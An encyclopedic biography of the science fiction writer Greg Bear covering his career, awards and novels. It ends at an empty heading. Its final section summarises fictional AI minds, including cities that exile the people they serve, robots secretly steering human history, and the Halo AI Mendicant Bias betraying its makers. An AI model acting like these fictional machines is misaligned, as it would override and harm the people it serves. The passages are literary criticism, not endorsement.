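# Greg Bear (1951–2022): the career of a hard science fiction writer

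## How did a San Diego fan become a professional writer?

Greg Bear (1951–2022) was an American science fiction writer who published nearly fifty books and won two Hugo and five Nebula Awards. Readers know him best for *Blood Music* and *Eon*, both published in 1985, and for later novels about artificial minds, Mars and human evolution. SF Encyclopedia's *Bear, Greg* describes the importance to the field of the six novels he published between 1985 and 1990 as hard to overrate. The novelist David Brin, quoted in the reference article *Bear, Greg(ory Dale) 1951-*, wrote that few authors have been "as influential in transforming the genre".

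Bear wrote hard science fiction, in which the plot depends on detailed, plausible science. He came to it through fandom, the organised community of science fiction and comics readers, with its clubs, conventions and amateur magazines (fanzines). Fans who belong to the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, vote each year for the Hugo Awards, one of the field's two main prizes. Professional writers vote for the other, the Nebula Awards, through the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA), now the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association. Neither award carried any money, according to a 1987 profile of Bear in the San Diego Reader, but a win helped to sell books. Both awards have separate categories for fiction of different lengths, from the short story through the novelette and novella to the novel.

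Bear's father served in the US Navy, and by the age of twelve Bear had lived in or travelled to Japan, the Philippines and Alaska. At six, in the Philippines, he saw the monster film *20 Million Miles to Earth* at the officers' club. That night he dreamed that the film's creature from Venus was coming out of his bedroom wall. He told The Daily Aztec, San Diego State's student newspaper, that he found this so cool he began putting together his own stories and pictures. According to his short autobiography, he finished his first story in Alaska when he was ten. By eleven or twelve he was reading Robert Heinlein, E. E. "Doc" Smith and Edgar Rice Burroughs, and at thirteen or fourteen he began sending stories to magazines.

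Bear sold his first story at fifteen. Robert Lowndes, the editor of *Famous Science Fiction*, bought "Destroyers" for ten dollars and printed it in the Winter 1967 issue, when Bear was sixteen. The very short story is set in a future or alternate world where some people hold licences to kill those whose ideology they oppose. Bear thought little of it afterwards. According to the bookseller Telltale Books, he left it out of all his collections, even the complete short fiction, though James L. Sutter reprinted it in a 2010 anthology, *Before They Were Giants*. Bear took another five years to sell a second story by his own count, or six by the San Diego Reader's.

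### Crawford High and Ray Bradbury

The sale mattered to Bear's friends. Scott Shaw!, a cartoonist who spells his name with the exclamation mark, remembered a little digest that looked almost like a fanzine, "but it was professional", and said Bear was the first of them to sell anything. His account appears in Klickstein, Schulte and colleagues, *Days of Comics Past*, an episode of an audio history based on the organisers' recollections. He and Bear attended Crawford High School in San Diego, which had about 3,700 pupils, along with the artist John Pound, the future physicist Roger Freedman and Dave Clark. They talked about science fiction every day at lunch. Then they found a teacher willing to sponsor an Underground Film Society, though they didn't quite know what underground films were, and met about once a week in a bungalow on the school grounds to compare new paperbacks and comics.

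The society also tried to film Ray Bradbury's time-travel story "A Sound of Thunder". Pound's mother ran a Montessori school, which could pass for an office. Shaw!'s father worked in security at the San Diego Zoo and got them behind the scenes to shoot the jungle. Clark was to animate the dinosaurs frame by frame, but they never finished the film.

In 1967, in the auditorium of San Diego High School, Bear asked Ray Bradbury what he thought of a high school film production. Bradbury responded warmly, and they began a friendship that lasted nearly 45 years, according to San Diego State University's *Ray Bradbury Remembered* (2012). On his last visit, when Bradbury was in bed, Bear noticed a volume of *Buck Rogers* strips with an introduction by Bradbury. Bradbury had forgotten writing it and asked Bear to read it to him. Bear called Bradbury the most influential writer in his life, and in *A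 Conversation with Greg Bear* he told Knollenberg that his Bradbury artwork was his favorite of his own paintings. Bradbury seems to have influenced him more by example than in style, since Bear based novels on genetics and physics, while Bradbury did not much like being called a science fiction writer.

### The first Comic-Con

In 1969 the Crawford friends, several of them now at college, began meeting with Ken Krueger, who sold books in the Ocean Beach district and had attended the first Worldcon in 1939. According to San Diego State University's *Roger Freedman Interview*, they called themselves the Junior Woodchucks, after the scouts in the Donald Duck comics. Krueger became their mentor, and after he died Bear wrote that he "looked like a dissolute devil, but he was our angel."

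The idea for a convention came from Shel Dorf, a comics enthusiast in his thirties who arrived from Detroit that summer, short of money and with old comics to sell. He answered an advertisement by Barry Alfonso, a boy of eleven or twelve who could not afford the collection and sent him to Richard Alf, a high school student with a mail-order comics business. Dorf had helped run the Detroit Triple Fan Fair, a convention for comics, science fiction and film, and wanted to start something like it in San Diego, but he knew nobody there and had no car. Alf later told the public broadcaster KPBS that he had a car and an income, and that he agreed to look into it.

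Alf recruited his neighbours Mike Towry and Bob Sourk. With Alfonso and Dan Stewart, they formed the first committee, and on 9 November 1969 Dorf took them to meet Jack Kirby, the comics artist who co-created Captain America. The committee members were comics fans and young dealers who had never heard of the Crawford group. The two groups met when Dorf came to one of the gatherings around Krueger and invited everybody to a formal meeting in the Clairemont neighbourhood. Clark recalled that Dorf pitched the convention there like a Mickey Rooney and Judy Garland film in which the kids put on a show in the barn.

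A one-day trial run at the U.S. Grant Hotel on 21 March 1970 drew about 100 people. The full convention, San Diego's Golden State Comic-Con, followed at the same hotel from 1 to 3 August and drew about 300. Krueger chaired it because Sourk had stepped down and Alf felt too inexperienced.

In *The Con is On* (Klickstein, Schulte and Tyler), Bear remembers the early conventions as "pretty chaotic" and himself as the one trying to bring in science fiction writers while others handled the comics. The biggest name they got was Bradbury, and Will Lund, another organiser, credits Bear with helping to get him. Alfonso gives a different account, which he heard from Alf. In it, Alf and Dorf approached Bradbury after a lecture at the University of California San Diego and learned that his fee was $2,000, but he agreed to come for free when Dorf declared on the spot that the convention was a non-profit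 organisation. Both accounts could be true, since Bear had known Bradbury for two years by then, but Lund does not explain how Bear helped.

The tapes are firmer evidence. *Recordings of the 1970 San Diego Comic-Con #1* (Towry, 2010) lists Bear on a science fiction panel with Krueger, Shaw! and Freedman. They talked for more than an hour and a half about the author A. E. van Vogt and about supermen and sex in science fiction.

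### One of five founders?

Bear does not fit the group of five young fans who helped start Comic-Con, though notices of his life often call him one of its five co-founders, including those in The Daily Aztec and on the memorial page Crawford High School Alumni's *In Memory of Gregory Dale Bear*. San Diego State University's *Making Comic Con History* (2012) describes five San Diegans aged 12 to 17 who were central to the first two conventions, in 1970. Bear was 18 at both and turned 19 two weeks after the second. Shel Dorf Tribute's *When did Shel Dorf Become Known as Comic-Con’s Founder?* (2009) names the original youngsters as Sourk, Alf, Alfonso, Stewart and Towry. Towry describes a founding group of six, which matches those five plus Dorf, and distinguishes them from "the Crawford guys", who included Bear.

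Jamie Coville's longer list of San Diego Comic-Con founders includes Bear. Coville, a convention-goer annoyed by people who falsely claimed to be founders, asked the surviving founders for a definitive list. Coville's *The Founders of San Diego Comic Con* gives sixteen names and reports that Towry, Alfonso, Shaw! and Lund confirmed them. This is the best authority available, partly because two of those four belonged to the original five and had the most to lose from a longer list. It also agrees with Shel Dorf Tribute's *Comic-Con 1969*, which does not list Bear on the November 1969 committee but includes him among the committee members of the first Comic-Con who spoke at a reunion panel in 2009.

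Bear was one of sixteen founders, and he joined after the first five had begun. Nobody has traced how he came to be counted among the five. Most likely, writers knew there had been five and assumed that the famous novelist was one of them. In *Greg Bear Remembers Richard Alf*, Bear (2012) describes the founders as a diverse group and wonders how far they would have got without Alf's guidance, "not to mention his VW". He also gave an interview for San Diego State University's oral history of the convention. The university's *Interviews* page quotes him on the crowds, whose "absolute enthusiastic energy" still astonished him.

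### Learning the trade

Bear enrolled at San Diego State in 1968. Freedman recalled that he began in astronomy, found it too mathematical and changed to English. He became a leading hard science fiction writer without a science degree. To compensate, he read journals and textbooks, visited laboratories and had scientists check his manuscripts for errors.

At the university, Bear found an ally in Elizabeth Chater, an English professor who shared his love of science fiction. In the early 1970s they introduced the university's first science fiction course. Bear was still an undergraduate with no teaching credentials, but Chater "kind of made me her assistant teacher", he told The Daily Aztec. The course drew many students. By Bear's account, the English department deeply resented its popularity, and there was a good deal of fighting over funds.

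He was also working as an artist. He had begun to paint seriously at sixteen, and his pictures later appeared on the magazines *Galaxy*, *Fantasy and Science Fiction* and *Vertex* and on several books. He illustrated some of his own and other people's stories. He also drew three pages of the *Star Trek Concordance Color Book* for fans in 1973, according to Fancyclopedia's *Greg Bear*, and was a founding member of the science fiction artists' association. He painted less as his writing began to pay. His last professional piece was a cover for a reissue of his own novel *Psychlone*.

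It took Bear some time to earn a living from writing. Between 1969 and 1975 he worked as a lecturer, technical writer, planetarium operator and bookshop clerk, and he taught short courses in San Diego's schools on ancient history, the history of science, and science fiction. He graduated in 1973 and was selling stories regularly by age twenty-three. In 1975 he moved to Los Angeles and agreed with his first wife that her income would cover living expenses and his would go into savings and holidays. Reference works date his career as a full-time writer from that year, though he still took part-time work as an artist and teacher to make ends meet.

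### The apprentice novels

*Hegira* was the first novel Bear sold, but he had finished another at nineteen. He completely rewrote that one and sold it to the publisher Berkley twelve or thirteen years later; the dates fit *The Infinity Concerto*, a fantasy published in 1984. He completed *Hegira* in 1974 and mailed it to publishers himself, collecting rejections until Dell bought it for $3,000 in 1977 and published it in 1979.

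The book follows a quest across a huge, hollow, artificial world, which turns out to be travelling with many others like it at the end of time. Together these worlds form a singularity that can survive the end of the universe and carry life into the next one. SF Encyclopedia says the book left an impression of "ambition far beyond the reach of talent", and finds the story overcrowded and overloaded with explanation, even in Bear's 1987 revision.

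*Psychlone*, a horror novel, also came out in 1979, and SF Encyclopedia places it among books that were far-reaching "but sometimes lame". The entry is more favorable about *Beyond Heaven's River*, which it dates to 1980 in its text and 1982 in its checklist. In that novel, a Japanese fighter pilot from the Second World War finds himself in a morally complicated galactic society 400 years later. The pilot is believable and comes to understand his situation at about the same pace as the reader. *Strength of Stones*, about cities governed by artificial minds, followed in 1981.

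This is the view of one critic, who knew how much better Bear's later books would be. Still, Bear revised three of these four novels for new editions in 1987 and 1988, so he evidently thought they could be improved.

Bear's story "The Venging" earned a Locus Award nomination in 1976. "The Wind from a Burning Woman", which *Analog* printed in October 1978, set environmentalist "Naderites" against technology-loving "Geshels", two factions he used again in *Eon*. In 1979 he moved back to San Diego, where he reviewed books for the *San Diego Union* and covered the Voyager spacecraft's planetary encounters for it from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena. He told the *San Diego Reader* that the city suited a science fiction writer because it was full of people who worked on space flight, defence and engineering. He told *Locus*, the field's trade magazine, that around that time Jim Turner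 of the small press Arkham House began talking to him about a collection of his stories. Turner was good at spotting authors who were about to do something interesting. The collection came out in 1983, the same year that magazines printed the two stories that won Bear his first Hugo and his first Nebulas.

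## Which stories and novels made his name?

*Asimov's Science Fiction* printed "Hardfought", the earlier of the two stories, in February 1983. In its far future, humans are at war with the Senexi, a species so old that it lives around gas giants, where the chemistry is simplest. Both sides preserve the memories of past generations. The Senexi store theirs in a living "brood mind", which expendable underlings called branch inds will die to protect. Humans use a machine, the mandate, which also teaches their young.

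To learn the enemy's weaknesses, the Senexi have captured a mandate and half a dozen human embryos. The brood mind sets a branch ind named Aryz to watch over the humans who grow from the embryos. Aryz is already too much of an individual for his kind, and he comes to understand the humans almost better than he understands other Senexi. One of his charges, a girl named Prufrax, believes she has trained to fight the Senexi and does not know she is their prisoner. The mandate gives her memories of things she cannot have lived through.

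Bear wrote the story in an invented vocabulary and gave no glossary. A "fib" is anything fictitious, and "the overness of the real" is objective reality. The magazine's introduction, probably by its new editor Shawna McCarthy, warned readers that this was not a story to skim before bed. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance, a science fiction blog, took six pages of notes and still did not feel confident outlining the plot. The reviewer interprets the story as anti-war, since neither side will let the other explain itself, and finds the alien easier to understand than the girl. John Clute, the critic who wrote Bear's entry in SF Encyclopedia, praises "a cognitive and linguistic density rarely found in sf".

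According to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Nebula Awards 1984*, professional writers chose "Hardfought" as best novella over work by Robert Silverberg and Michael Bishop. "Hardfought" is hard to read, and fans at Worldcon unsurprisingly preferred Timothy Zahn's "Cascade Point".

### *Blood Music*

*Analog* published the novelette "Blood Music" four months after "Hardfought". This time fans and professionals agreed, and the story won the Nebula and then the Hugo. The Hugo Awards' *1984 Hugo Awards* lists George R. R. Martin, Connie Willis and Kim Stanley Robinson among the losing nominees. The story, about a scientist who goes one step too far, is much plainer than "Hardfought". Bear expanded it into the 1985 novel of the same name.

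The premise is that a living cell already stores and processes information, so a good enough engineer could make it compute. Vergil Ulam, who works for a biotechnology company, turns his own white blood cells into simple computers. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself, planning to smuggle them out and continue his work elsewhere.

Inside Ulam's body, the cells multiply and rewrite their own genetic material until they become self-aware. He calls them noocytes, from the Greek word for mind. They build a civilisation in him and improve their surroundings, which gives him better eyesight, posture, strength and intelligence. Then they spread to other people, some of whom find they can talk with their own cells. The noocytes go on to absorb humans and other organisms until most of the life in North America forms one mass about 7,000 kilometres wide, with a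 single higher mind that includes the people they absorbed.

The novel's last step depends on physics rather than biology. Reality in the book depends partly on who is observing it, and trillions of thinking cells are far more observers than it can support. As their number rises, the world around them becomes unstable, and the noocytes have to leave for a form of existence in which thought needs no physical matter.

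In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Greg Bear* (2020), Bear said he expanded the novelette because he had more to say, and that doing so turned one of his best short stories into one of his best novels. Kirkus Reviews' *Tangents* (1989), a review of a collection that reprinted the novelette, said he had "overexpanded" it, but also complained that the short version lapsed into "talky improbabilities". The Wertzone, a review blog, gives the novel four and a half stars out of five, but says its final development comes out of nowhere in the last few chapters.

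Several critics have noted that the ending closely resembles that of Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), in which humanity's children merge into a cosmic mind. Clute accepts the comparison but still dates Bear's real strength as a novelist from this book. The novel was nominated for the Hugo and Nebula awards without winning either, and it won the Prix Apollo in France.

*Blood Music* also has a reputation as the first fiction about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, though most people who have written about the book claim less. The introduction to Lightspeed magazine's *Interview: Greg Bear* calls him "one of the first authors" on the subject. Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (6)*, puts him "among the first" only for "wet" nanotechnology, which works with living cells, as a way of speeding up human evolution. If microscopic machines count, the book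 was not the first, because Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac" ends with such machines building a new factory. Bear may have been the first to base the idea on engineered cells, but this remains unproven.

### *Eon*

Bear's other novel of 1985, *Eon*, had trouble finding a publisher. By his own account in Lightspeed, he sent out sample chapters and an outline. A very conservative publisher rejected the book for political reasons and later "regretted that mightily". Another could have bought three books but took only *Blood Music* and *The Infinity Concerto*. Several major houses also turned *Eon* down before Jim Frenkel of Bluejay Books bought it and marketed it to Britain.

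There the editor Malcolm Edwards recommended it to the publisher Anthony Cheetham, who called it "the Gone with the Wind of science fiction" and publicised it heavily. It became a substantial bestseller in Britain, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. Its success abroad raised interest in the United States, where Tor's paperback sold so well that it helped the Bears buy their house in Seattle.

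Bear was speaking some twenty-five years later and gave no sales figures. He may also have confused two British publishers, since he connects the book with Century Hutchinson, but the Science Fiction Awards Database lists Gollancz as the publisher of *Eon* when it was shortlisted for Britain's Arthur C. Clarke Award. The same records fit his account of a slow start at home. *Eon* reached neither the Hugo nor the Nebula ballot, and *Locus* readers placed it twelfth among the year's science fiction novels, one place below *Blood Music*.

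*Eon* (1985) begins with the arrival of a hollowed-out asteroid from an alternate timeline. Explorers find that its last chamber opens into an infinitely long corridor. A computer-run society lives partway along the corridor, and its members can copy their minds into machines. The scale of the story grows with each discovery, and the sequel, *Eternity* (1988), deals with the order and end of the whole universe.

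Bear told the Science Fiction Book Club that Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which astronauts explore a huge alien cylinder, had helped him work out the orbits in *Eon* and the physics inside its asteroid. He said Clarke loved *Eon* once he got past page 75, because until then it had seemed too much like Clarke's own book.

Readers hoped a third book would go further down the corridor, but Bear wrote a prequel, *Legacy* (1995), to explore ideas in biology that he later developed in *Slant* and *Darwin's Radio*. Clute considers *Eon* more conventional than *Blood Music* but more enthralling, and "perhaps the best-constructed epic of Cosmology yet written in the field".

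### "Tangents" and the SFWA presidency

"Tangents", which *Omni* published in January 1986, is about a fourth spatial dimension. If a solid object passed through a flat world, the inhabitants would see only a series of changing slices, an idea Edwin Abbott used in *Flatland* (1884). In the same way, a four-dimensional being would appear to us as solid shapes that grow, change and vanish. In Bear's story, a thinly disguised Alan Turing, the British mathematician convicted in 1952 for homosexual acts, befriends a young boy and escapes through the fourth dimension from a world that has treated him badly.

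Bear's short story "Tangents" won both the Nebula and the Hugo, and The Hugo Awards' *1987 Hugo Awards* shows that it beat Isaac Asimov's "Robot Dreams". Kirkus's reviewer called it an "angry parable" and probably the most impressive piece in the 1989 collection of the same name. The blogger at From the Heart of Europe found it good fun in 2000 but thought it didn't quite work, and still thought so on rereading it twenty years later.

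Worldcon met in Brighton that year, and Bear got to know Doris Lessing there. She was one of the guests of honour and later won the Nobel Prize in Literature. After the convention, she read his books and gave him praise he could quote.

The next year he became president of SFWA, a post he held until 1990, according to Locus. He won none of his Nebulas in those years. His novelette "Sisters" was on the 1990 ballot but lost to Connie Willis's "At the Rialto".

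### *Moving Mars*

*Moving Mars* (1993) takes place in the same future history as *Queen of Angels* and follows the Martian settlers as they free themselves from a paranoid Earth. Its scientific premise is that matter is fundamentally information, and that anyone who can rewrite the information can change the matter, including its location. Martian scientists learn to do this with the help of "thinkers", Bear's word for advanced artificial minds. The discovery gives a small colony a power that Earth has good reason to fear. In the end the Martians move their planet out of the Solar System and into orbit around a distant star, so the title, as Clute remarks, "is meant literally".

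Kim Stanley Robinson was publishing his own Mars novels in the same years, and reviewers could hardly avoid comparing them with Bear's *Moving Mars*. Robinson's *Red Mars* won the Nebula in 1994. *Moving Mars* won the following year over nominees including Robinson's *Green Mars* and Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower*, according to SFWA's *Nebula Awards Nominees and Winners*. Clute thinks that Robinson argues for every speculation more resolutely, and that Bear's story has a freer sweep in return. Bear never wrote a sequel. When a reader asked for one in 2020, he answered that "Leave them wanting more!" was a principle science fiction shared with comedy.

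### The Darwin novels

*Darwin's Radio* (1999) supposes that the many remnants of old viruses in the human genome have a purpose. A retrovirus copies its genes into the DNA of the cell it infects, and if that is an egg or sperm cell, later generations inherit the copy. In the novel, these old viruses become active in times of stress and reshuffle the genome, and a new kind of human is born within a generation.

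Bear tells *Darwin's Radio* as a medical thriller. The anthropologist Mitch Rafelson finds the mummified bodies of a Neanderthal couple and their abnormal baby in an Alpine ice cave. Kaye Lang, a molecular biologist, finds signs that "junk" DNA has a function. A disease called SHEVA is infecting pregnant women, who lose the fetus and then develop a second one that the virus has altered. Health officials see an epidemic, but Lang and Rafelson come to think that SHEVA is the next step in human evolution, and that the previous step produced the Neanderthal couple's baby, an early modern human. They struggle to persuade other scientists.

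Publishers Weekly called *Darwin's Radio* "riveting". Russ Allbery, who reviews books on his own website, saw it as the opposite of a Michael Crichton novel. He argues that in Crichton's books science unleashes the nightmare, while Bear's characters turn to science to understand a strange natural world.

Michael Goldman, a biologist at San Francisco State University, gave the novel a surprisingly friendly review in *Nature* (Goldman, 2000). He starts by admitting that although most biologists believe small changes in gene frequencies can explain the origin of species, nobody has observed and catalogued the changes that create one. Bear fills that gap with mobile pieces of DNA, which Barbara McClintock had found in maize long before, and Goldman is "not afraid of this concept". He also finds it fairly credible that stress could set them off, because viruses lying dormant in bacterial chromosomes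 cut themselves out when the bacterium is under stress.

The speed and direction of the change in the novel are harder to accept. Goldman thinks that a change within about one generation "might be a little too radical at the moment". If pieces of DNA jumped about at random, there would be no chance of a beneficial result, and Bear partly concedes this by filling much of the book with terribly malformed fetuses. But Goldman notes that mobile elements tend to land at certain sites, which might limit the damage, and that some carry switches that respond to signals in the developing embryo. An element that landed near a gene could change when or where the gene acts, and the result might be "a different, yet perfectly viable, organism".

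Goldman finds it hard to imagine the most ambitious part of the premise, a sort of computer in the genome that takes in information about the environment and works through several designs for the next human being, but still calls the book "superb 'hard' science fiction", however preposterous or prophetic its science may be. This is one biologist's opinion, and it supports the separate parts of Bear's mechanism much better than the whole. Bear also stretched the theory he started from, Stephen Jay Gould's argument that evolution happens in bursts, since Gould's bursts last thousands of years.

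In *Darwin's Children* (2003) the new humans are growing up. They speak in two streams at once and also communicate by scent and changing patterns of freckles. About 2.5 million have survived, and the US government keeps most of them in special schools or camps. Lang and Rafelson hide their own daughter, Stella Nova. Lang also has a religious experience, which Bear examines in the story through a brain scanner. He says in an epilogue that he is not arguing for a God who directs evolution.

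Goldman (2003), in *Living with the Neanderthals*, also reviewed this novel for *Nature* and found some mistakes. Bear calls a child with 52 chromosomes polyploid, but 52 is not a multiple of the basic human set of 23, so the correct word is aneuploid. Goldman also noticed that Bear accepted the new estimate of 30,000 human genes but rejected the less controversial view that we do not descend from Neanderthals. Later evidence partly supported Bear on that point. In 2010 geneticists found that many living people carry some Neanderthal DNA, though it came from interbreeding and not from a virus.

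### Two Hugos and five Nebulas

*Darwin's Radio* won Bear his last Nebula on 28 April 2001 in Beverly Hills, as *Locus* reported in *Nebula Awards Winners* (2001). The table gives the year of the ceremony for each award.

| Title | Category | First published | Nebula | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hardfought" | Novella | 1983 | 1984 | – |
| "Blood Music" | Novelette | 1983 | 1984 | 1984 |
| "Tangents" | Short story | 1986 | 1987 | 1987 |
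| *Moving Mars* | Novel | 1993 | 1995 | – |
| *Darwin's Radio* | Novel | 1999 | 2001 | – |

Other lists give different Nebula years because SFWA dates the award by the year of eligibility. Its site lists *Moving Mars* as the winner for 1994 and *Darwin's Radio* for 2000, though each book came out a year earlier. The gap probably comes from a rule, described by SF Encyclopedia, that for some time let authors submit a later edition, usually the paperback, instead of the original hardcover.

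Bear and Connie Willis are the only writers to have won Nebulas for novel, novella, novelette and short story, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Nebula Awards Winners By Name*, which runs to the 2025 ceremony. Literary Hub's *Here are the winners of the 61st Annual Nebula Awards* adds no third name for 2026. Willis completed the set in 1993 and Bear in 1995. Ursula K. Le Guin and Nancy Kress won six Nebulas each, but Le Guin never won for a novella and Kress never won for a novel. Bear's publisher, Tor Publishing Group, describes him as "one of only two authors to win a Nebula in every category", which is true only of the four categories for fiction by length. Bear won none of the Nebulas that SFWA has given for scripts, game writing and, since 2026, poetry.

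### How good was he?

Clute bases his case for Bear on the six novels of 1985 to 1990. These would be *Blood Music*, *Eon*, *The Forge of God*, *Eternity*, *Queen of Angels* and the short novel *Heads*, leaving out a fantasy, *The Serpent Mage*. Clute thinks Lucius Shepard had a better grasp of fiction as an art, Robinson could imagine a more closely argued world, and William Gibson gave cyberpunk a home. But he thinks only Orson Scott Card matched Bear in that decade as the voice of American science fiction.

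Clute thinks most hard science fiction fails as literature because its writers assume that plasma physics is harder to understand than people. He thinks Bear's novels of the later 1980s matter because their characters are more difficult to describe than their physics. Thornton (2022), in *Greg Bear (1951-2022)*, similarly judges the characters in *Eon* to be better than those of Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

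In the middle of what Clute regards as Bear's great period, Kirkus's reviewer complained of "an almost willful lack of control and direction" and of a major talent "slowly but surely wasting away". The review was of a book of short pieces, some of them old, so it is weak evidence about the novels. The prizes are a better reason to doubt Clute's view. Three of the six novels reached the Hugo ballot and two the Nebula ballot, but none won either award. Both of Bear's Nebulas for novels came later, for books that Clute ranks below the best of the 1980s.

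Some readers have found *Queen of Angels* congested, and Clute sees the same fault in *Vitals* (2002), a thriller about human ageing, and in the political manoeuvring of *Darwin's Children*. Clute also writes that Bear seemed to have "begun to mark time" around the turn of the century, writing sequels set in other people's worlds and collecting his shorter fiction. But one of those sequels, *Dinosaur Summer* (1998), which continues Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World*, won the Endeavour Award for the best book by a writer from the Pacific Northwest. Clute finds "renewed vigour" in *Darwin's Radio*, which appeared only a year later, so any slack period was short.

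## What did he write and say about artificial minds and dangerous technology?

Bear's *Strength of Stones* (1981), published four years before the novel version of *Blood Music*, is set among mobile cities run by artificial minds. GeekWire's obituary of Bear says that these cities "rise up against their human creators". SF Encyclopedia instead says that the cities have exiled the people they were supposed to serve and no longer work properly themselves.

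The Encyclopedia is the better source on the novel, because Clute discusses it as part of a survey of Bear's whole career, while GeekWire gives it one sentence and dates it a year late. Bear's cities were supposed to look after people but threw them out. Calling this a revolt is misleading, because it suggests machines that want to rule people or destroy them.

### The machines that destroy Earth

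In Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), self-replicating machines that kill on purpose reach Earth in the near future. Self-replicating probes, often called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, would build copies of themselves from material they found along the way, and their descendants could spread across the galaxy.

The story begins in the California desert, where a dying alien announces in English that it has bad news. The attackers drop a piece of neutronium, the immensely dense matter of neutron stars, into the Earth, followed by a piece of its antimatter equivalent. The two meet in the core and annihilate each other, destroying the planet. The American president does nothing to stop the attack. Meanwhile, a rival group of machines collects seeds, DNA and human records, and carries a handful of people to safety. Even these rescuers take control of the minds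 of the humans who help them.

Bear told readers on his website that his father-in-law, the science fiction writer Poul Anderson, had helped him work out the orbits (*Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives*, 2006). Clute found the book "darkly exhilarating" because most hard science fiction assumed that the fittest would survive any catastrophe. He thinks the sequel, *Anvil of Stars* (1992), lessens its impact. In it, young survivors cross space in an alien ship to take revenge on the apparent makers of the machines. Bear never wrote the third volume that readers expected.

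The plot also answers the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy seems to have so many places for them. Bear told Lightspeed that his answer came out of arguments with David Brin in 1982 and 1983. Other civilisations may be keeping quiet, like animals in a dangerous jungle, because they fear killer probes, while humans "have been cheeping like birds in a nest". The weakness of this answer is that every civilisation must hide or die, since we might hear a single loud one that survived.

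### How Jill becomes self-aware

*Queen of Angels* (1990) is Bear's closest look at what a machine mind might lack. The novel is set in Los Angeles in 2047, and three of its four plots concern Emmanuel Goldsmith, a well-known poet who has murdered a group of his followers. The police officer Mary Choy hunts for him, the psychologist Martin Burke enters his mind to find out why he did it, and a surviving follower, Richard Fettle, struggles to write about the crime. The fourth plot concerns Jill, an artificial mind who monitors a probe sent to Alpha Centauri B. A less powerful mind, AXIS, controls the probe.

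In *Queen of Angels*, Jill is far more intelligent than any human, but she is not self-aware. The blogger stoutfellow points out in a 2007 post, also titled *Queen of Angels*, that she knows this about herself and finds it puzzling. Neither intelligence nor true statements about oneself can therefore count as evidence of a self in the novel, because Jill is capable of both before she has one. A reader reviewing the novel on LibraryCat says that AXIS and Jill both reach self-awareness through grief and mourning.

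Jill has to work out how AXIS is responding to what it finds, partly by talking with her builder and with herself. Commentators on the novel's version of the internet follow the probe's reports and end in despair. As stoutfellow notes, what they hoped to find has appeared, but in a different place. A sceptic could object that a machine might imitate grief as easily as conversation. Bear avoids the problem by letting readers overhear Jill talking to herself, but such self-talk would not settle the matter for anyone examining a real machine.

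The novel's theory of mind complicates the question of guilt. It resembles the theory that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed in *The Society of Mind*, in which a mind is a collection of partly independent agents, most of them unconscious. The self is only one agent, which appears late and organises the others. Burke has found a way to reach the lower agents through a symbolic landscape he calls the Country of the Mind. If the self is one agent among many, it is hard to know which part of Goldsmith committed the murders, or whether punishing him would affect that part.

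The Selectors, a vigilante movement, seize people they consider criminals and torture them with a perverted form of Burke's technique. According to the Kirkus review of *Queen of Angels*, Choy frees Goldsmith's brother, whom the Selectors are punishing by mistake. Stoutfellow thinks Jill's plot complements the other three, though it seems separate from them. One possible connection is that a machine with a self can also be responsible for what she does.

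In the sequel, *Slant* (1997), the danger comes mainly from the people who built and own Roddy, a neural network made of bacteria. Tor Publishing Group's *Slant* describes how Jill receives a request for contact from Roddy, an artificial mind that she does not know and did not help to design. Kirkus Reviews' *Slant* explains that Roddy runs Omphalos, a fortress disguised as a store of frozen bodies and valuables. Its owners, a secret society of the very rich, plan to hide there while they destroy the society outside. Roddy's unstable creator, Seefa Schnee, has already released a virus built with nanotechnology.

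### Thinkers

Bear explained what he meant by a thinker in an interview with the magazine editor Loren Means, and later revised the text (Means, 2004, in *New Wave to Hard Science Fiction*). He distinguished thinkers from computers by how people instruct them. A computer needs a formal program, but a thinker can handle "non-formal programming, in other words, talking". He said a thinker gives useful answers if it feels inclined to, and is more like a programmer than a program. Means was struck that a machine writes poetry in *Queen of Angels*. Bear replied that thinkers would write poetry at least as much as teenagers do, and perhaps for the same reason, frustration at being unable to express their changing states clearly.

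The short novel *Heads* (1990) adds a thinker that uses quantum logic to explore many possible answers at once. Bear told Means that it would sometimes answer a question its user might have asked in another universe, "which could be frustrating". The novel is set on the Moon, where researchers are trying to reach absolute zero and one of a collection of frozen heads may belong to the founder of a manipulative twentieth-century sect.

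Physicists were soon trying to build quantum computers, but Bear did not claim to have predicted them. He called his fictional machines "spooky and mystical" and said the real ones, which solved formal problems, took "quite a different approach". He also thought a few pioneers, such as the physicist David Deutsch, had probably been exploring the idea for years before Bear wrote about it.

By *Moving Mars*, thinkers are helping scientists move a planet. Bear wrote the beginning of this history last. *Mariposa* (2009) is a thriller in which attempts to alter the brains of government agents go wrong. It introduces Jones, an early artificial mind made by Mind Design, the company where Jill works in *Slant*. In the *Greg Bear Discussion Board Archives* (2011), he said that *Quantico* and *Mariposa* take place before *Queen of Angels*, and *Heads* and *Moving Mars* take place later.

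### Robots in other writers' worlds

Bear had less freedom with the artificial minds in his franchise novels. *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) continues a series by Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey three laws. They must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, they must obey humans, and they must protect themselves. Earlier laws override later ones. Asimov later added a higher law requiring robots to protect humanity as a whole.

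In Bear's novel, robots secretly guide human history under this higher law, and a rival group of robots rejects it. Radiation from an exploding star frees one robot, Lodovik Trema, from the laws, and he has to decide for himself how to treat humans. Much like Jill, he has to make moral sense of himself without a rule to rely on.

Mendicant Bias, in Bear's Halo novels, is a military artificial mind that turns against the Forerunners, the ancient civilisation that built it. The makers of the Halo games had already told of this betrayal in *Halo 3* (2007), so what looks like Bear's plainest story of a machine revolt did not originate with him, though he could shape the machine's motive. After *Halo: Cryptum* (2011), a confused reader asked on Bear's message board whether an alien prisoner was controlling the machine. Bear answered that most of the reader's questions concerned plot points he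 had deliberately left for later volumes.

### Immortals, surveillance and signals to aliens

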